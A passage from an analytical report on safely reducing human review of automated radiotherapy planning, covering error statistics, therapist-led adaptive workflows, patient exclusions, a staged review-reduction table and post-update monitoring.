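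A lower rate of seriously flawed plans than today's is also not quite enough to justify removing review. Suppose, with invented figures, that a department now treats 2 patients in 1,000 with a seriously flawed plan, and that automated planning would reduce this to 0.5 with full review or 1.5 without it. Removing review would improve on current practice but still cause one more serious fault per 1,000 patients than keeping it.

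Whether that is acceptable depends on how else the reviewers could use their time. Stanford's physicists took 11 minutes per review with their script, so 1,000 reviews take about 185 hours. If oncologists and physicists could prevent more than one serious fault by spending those hours on target outlines, the change would be worthwhile.

A direct trial is unlikely to establish whether review can safely be removed. If the current error rate is 1 in 1,000, a study would need roughly 12,000 plans in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate without review is less than twice as high. Two departments with the same average error rate can also carry different risks, because human errors tend to affect one patient at a time, while a software fault can cause a year's worth of errors in a week.

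### Adaptive radiotherapy without a physician in the room

The closest precedent is online adaptive radiotherapy. Staff scan the patient on the treatment table, software fits the outlines to that day's anatomy and makes a new plan, and someone approves it while the patient lies still. In the early process described in *Online Adaptive Radiation Therapy*, the attending physician always reviewed the organ outlines. This requires a physician at every session, so some centres have given the task to radiation therapists or physicists.

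*Treatment time and learning curve analysis of 1.5 T MR-Linac workflows* (Westerhoff, Raaijmakers and colleagues, 2024) analysed 4,942 sessions at University Medical Center Utrecht for 645 patients with prostate cancer, rectal cancer or lymph node metastases. Therapists led 4,521 of the sessions (91%). In 2,316 of these, the software only shifted the existing plan to match the patient's position. In the other 2,205, the therapists corrected the outlines near the target and the software made a full new plan.

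One therapist looked after the patient and the scanner, a second handled the images and outlines, and a third made and checked the plan. An oncologist and a physicist were on call, and the therapists had to consult them if the new plan missed a clinical goal that the original plan had met. Oncologists reviewed the plans afterwards.

The hospital shifted responsibility from oncologists to therapists in stages. At the start, in 2018, oncologists made and approved the plans. They then supervised therapists carrying out each step, and therapists began to lead sessions in December 2019. The specialised team grew from 4 to 20 people, and the hospital trained new members one at a time.

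The handover did not slow treatment. For prostate patients who needed a full new plan, the average time from scan to approved plan fell from 28 to 25 minutes, and for the other groups it did not change significantly. But Westerhoff and colleagues measured only time. They call the therapist-led workflow safe because earlier studies at the hospital had found therapists' and oncologists' outlines comparable. Nobody published a count of serious faults in the 4,521 sessions. If there had been none, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on their rate at about 1 in 1,500 sessions, or somewhat higher because sessions for the same patient are not independent.

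In *Feasibility of Conebeam CT-based online adaptive radiotherapy for neoadjuvant treatment*, five therapists took an outlining course and a workshop on the department's own criteria, then practised individually for 40 hours. An oncologist and a physicist supervised them for the first 12 patients with rectal cancer. Twelve patients are enough to see whether staff have learned the steps, but even if none had a serious mistake, that result would be compatible with a serious mistake rate of up to 22%.

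*Leveraging CT-based online adaptive radiotherapy for dose escalation in hypofractionated radiotherapy* describes a lung cancer team that splits authority by task. A physician leads the first of the 15 sessions and at least one a week after that, and physicists lead the rest. Someone checks the outlines, plan and images of each physicist-led session offline the same day, and a physician trained in adaptive treatment is always on site. Only an attending physician may redraw the target. Otherwise, the software carries the existing target over to the new scan without changing its shape.

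*Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* considers a hypothetical version in which an oncologist and a physicist attend the first session, and two therapists handle later sessions alone but can call for help. *Proposal and Evaluation of a Physician-Free, Real-Time On-Table Adaptive Radiotherapy (PF-ROAR) Workflow* also assigns the physician's tasks to other staff, but only for carefully selected patients.

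Physicians can also keep reviewing the target but have less to correct. *Optimizing Workflow for Cone Beam Computed Tomography-Based Online Adaptive Radiation Therapy* covers 613 sessions for 34 prostate cancer patients. Therapists first corrected the organs that the software uses to place the target. The target then needed manual changes in 61% of sessions when they had corrected two organs, 51% when they had corrected three, and 11% when they had corrected five. The physician's median review time fell from 5 minutes or more to 2.5. Better organ outlines probably explain most of this. But few corrections can also mean that reviewers are accepting what they see, as with the physicians in Essen who under-corrected bladder outlines.

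In all these workflows, a person still approves the plan and can compare it with a physician-approved plan for the same patient, and a mistake affects one session, not the whole course. None of this is true of a first plan that nobody reviews. The reviewer's expertise also matters. In the debate by Cardenas and colleagues, Harms points to safety analyses of adaptive treatment that found expert oversight critical. Kisling and colleagues report from earlier work that non-specialists are unlikely to spot badly shaped beams reliably, even with correct examples to refer to.

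Outside radiotherapy, Utah is testing a scheme that goes further, in which an AI service called Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach the pharmacy, the next 1,000 afterwards, and then 5–10% each month. The state has since tightened the first step, which now requires review of 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines and the state's approval, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For a second company, the office requires more than 98% agreement with physicians in the first 250 requests. A system with four disagreements would pass, although its true disagreement rate could be as high as 3.6%. In July, Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*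 (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every refill. In data up to September, two reviewing physicians had both disagreed with the AI over safety in 13 renewals, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The pilot has so far set out a timetable for withdrawing review but provides little evidence on what happens afterwards.

### Which patients to leave out

A hospital should begin with one common treatment, such as a standard prostate prescription, and write down which patients qualify. Some patients should stay under full review however well the software performs.

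Repeat irradiation is the clearest case. The safe dose depends on where the earlier dose went, how long ago the patient received it and how far the tissue has recovered. An ordinary scorecard contains none of this information, and the records may be at another hospital. Excluding these patients depends on someone entering their history correctly. Kisling and colleagues assigned a risk score of 4 × 9 × 5 = 180 to incorrect answers about a patient's suitability, even with the RPA's checks in place. The hospital should therefore search its treatment records for every patient rather than rely on the form alone.

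The software has few patients with unusual anatomy to learn from, and the hospital has few to test it on. A hospital that treats 20 such patients a year would need 150 years to collect 3,000 plans. These patients include people with metal implants, missing or displaced organs, or a target much larger than those in the test plans. They also include patients too large for the scanner's field of view, a problem that still scored 240 in the RPA analysis after the developers added their checks. Software can measure some of these features and exclude the patient automatically, but a measurement taken from a wrong outline will be wrong.

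Treatments with a very high dose per session leave little or no time to correct a mistake. A faulty plan delivers about 3% of its dose in the first session if there are 30 sessions, 20% if there are five, and all of it if there is only one. Larger doses per session also do more damage per gray. Under the linear-quadratic model, the usual way to compare schedules, 12 Gy to the spinal cord in one session is roughly equivalent to 42 Gy in sessions of 2 Gy, if the cord's α/β ratio (a measure of its sensitivity to the size of each dose) is 2 Gy. Utrecht's therapists do lead sessions of 7 Gy or more, but they start from a plan that an oncologist has approved.

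Plans for patients who need a different trade-off, such as the patient with interstitial lung disease in Harms's example, should also still be reviewed. Scan measurements won't reliably identify all of these patients, so the oncologist should be able to require review for anyone when ordering the plan.

### Five stages

For the remaining patients, a hospital could withdraw review in the stages below, where a "missed fault" means a serious fault that the automatic check did not flag.

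| Stage | Condition for entering | What people review | Reason to go back | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Eligible patients | Written rules on who qualifies, and a list of failure modes | Every automated plan, while patients receive manual ones | The rules admit someone the software can't handle | Patients wrongly admitted |
| 2. Full review | 100 plans from stage 1 with no missed fault | Every plan before treatment | A serious fault that nobody can explain | Every correction and its severity |
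| 3. Delayed review | 300 plans from stage 2 with no missed fault | Flagged plans before treatment, the rest before the second session | One missed fault | Late reviews, and courses changed after the first session |
| 4. Sampled review | 3,000 reviewed plans in a row with no missed fault | Flagged plans, and a random 20% of the rest before the second session | One missed fault, whoever finds it | Share of plans flagged, and trends in dose |
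| 5. Exceptions only | A year of stage 4 with no missed fault, and a test on 450 flawed plans with none missed | Flagged plans only, with a later audit of 5% of the rest | One missed fault, or one planted fault that the check lets through | The same trends, and planted faults every month |

These numbers are a starting point, and a department with a different threshold can recalculate them using the rule of three. For now, the device clearances and national rules described earlier would prevent many hospitals from moving beyond full review.

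In the first two stages, reviewers should record their verdict before they see the result of the automatic check. Otherwise the hospital can't tell whether they would have found a fault that the check missed. If they report no missed faults, that may only mean that they trusted the check.

Delayed review can start after 300 plans, which bring the limit to 1%, because a fault does less harm if a reviewer can still stop treatment early. Suppose the lung patient's plan would give the spinal cord 60 Gy over 30 sessions. If a reviewer stops it before the second session, the cord has received 2 Gy. The record system should block the second session until someone has signed off on the plan, just as many systems now block the first.

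This stage reduces waiting time but saves no staff time, since people still review every plan. It also adds to the count of reviewed plans without extra work. A small department might never reach 3,000 reviewed plans and could reasonably stay at this stage permanently.

Sampled review is the first stage that saves reviewers work, and the first in which a patient can complete a course of treatment on a plan that nobody has seen. The sample size determines how many patients a new fault can affect before anyone finds it. If reviewers see a share s of the plans, the hospital can be 95% sure of finding the fault by the time it has affected about 3/s patients, which is 15 patients with a 20% sample, 30 with 10% and 60 with 5%. These numbers are the same for rare and common faults, although a rare fault takes longer to affect that many patients. If reviewers recognise the fault only two thirds of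 the time, the number for a 20% sample rises from 15 to 22.

Staff should not know in advance which plans the hospital will sample, or they may take more care with those. This is also the first stage that can show whether therapists and physicists work differently once they know that most plans have had no reviewer.

In the last stage, the 5% audit is there to detect changes in the software and no longer protects the patients whose plans it covers. Without it, the hospital would learn of a new kind of fault only if a therapist happened to notice something odd or patients were injured. The test on 450 flawed plans covers failure modes that may not have occurred in the 3,000 real plans. Its size assumes that 15% of plans are unacceptable, and a better planner would need a smaller test.

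The hospital should return to full review the same day it finds a missed fault, and search the plans of everyone under treatment for the same problem. The fault may be the first of many with the same cause, and waiting for a second means exposing more patients. This may seem excessive, since even if the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, a run of 1,000 plans has a 63% chance of containing at least one missed fault. If the cause was a single mislabelled scan, staff can add a check for it and resume quickly. If it was the planning software, the count should start again from zero.

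### Monitoring after a change

A clean record applies only to the software version that produced it, because an update can make plans miss more goals, as happened with Eindhoven's breast model. Before installing an update, a hospital should plan the same 100 past patients with the old and new versions and compare the results patient by patient. This quickly reveals a general shift in dose, but it can miss a fault that affects one patient in 100. If the update changes the plans, the department should therefore return to full review for the next 300 plans. If all 100 new plans match the old ones within a tolerance set beforehand, going back one stage is probably enough.

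Changes to the protocol need to be handled the same way. A new margin, prescription, scanner or treatment machine can make the check's expected ranges wrong even if the software hasn't changed. In Utrecht, delivering radiation to rectal cancer patients took longer after the hospital added beams and segments to its plan template. Westerhoff and colleagues found this in records they were using to study something else.

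Westerhoff and colleagues used a cumulative sum chart, which also suits dose monitoring. For each new plan, software subtracts the expected value from the actual one and adds the difference to a running total. Suppose the mean heart dose normally varies by about 1 Gy either side of its expected value, and an update raises it by 0.3 Gy. No single plan would look unusual, but after 100 plans the total would have climbed by about 30 Gy, while chance alone would typically move it by about 10 Gy. The hospital has to set the expected value in advance, from plans that people reviewed. Westerhoff and colleagues took theirs from the same sessions they were analysing, and they warn that the turning points on such a chart shift as more cases are added.

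It also helps to chart the share of plans that the check flags. If it falls from 20% to 8% after an update, the planner may have improved or the check may have stopped working. Running the check on a few plans with deliberate faults will show which. In the debate with Harms, Cardenas similarly warns that automation without adequate testing and monitoring "simply allows mistakes to propagate faster".

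These triggers work only if the hospital can return to full review. For 1,000 plans a year, that takes about 185 hours of physics time at Stanford's pace, plus the oncologists' time, and reviewers who can still recognize a bad plan. A department that has cut its reviewers will be tempted to explain a fault away. Departments should therefore keep enough trained reviewers to cover every plan, and rehearse the return to full review for a week each year.
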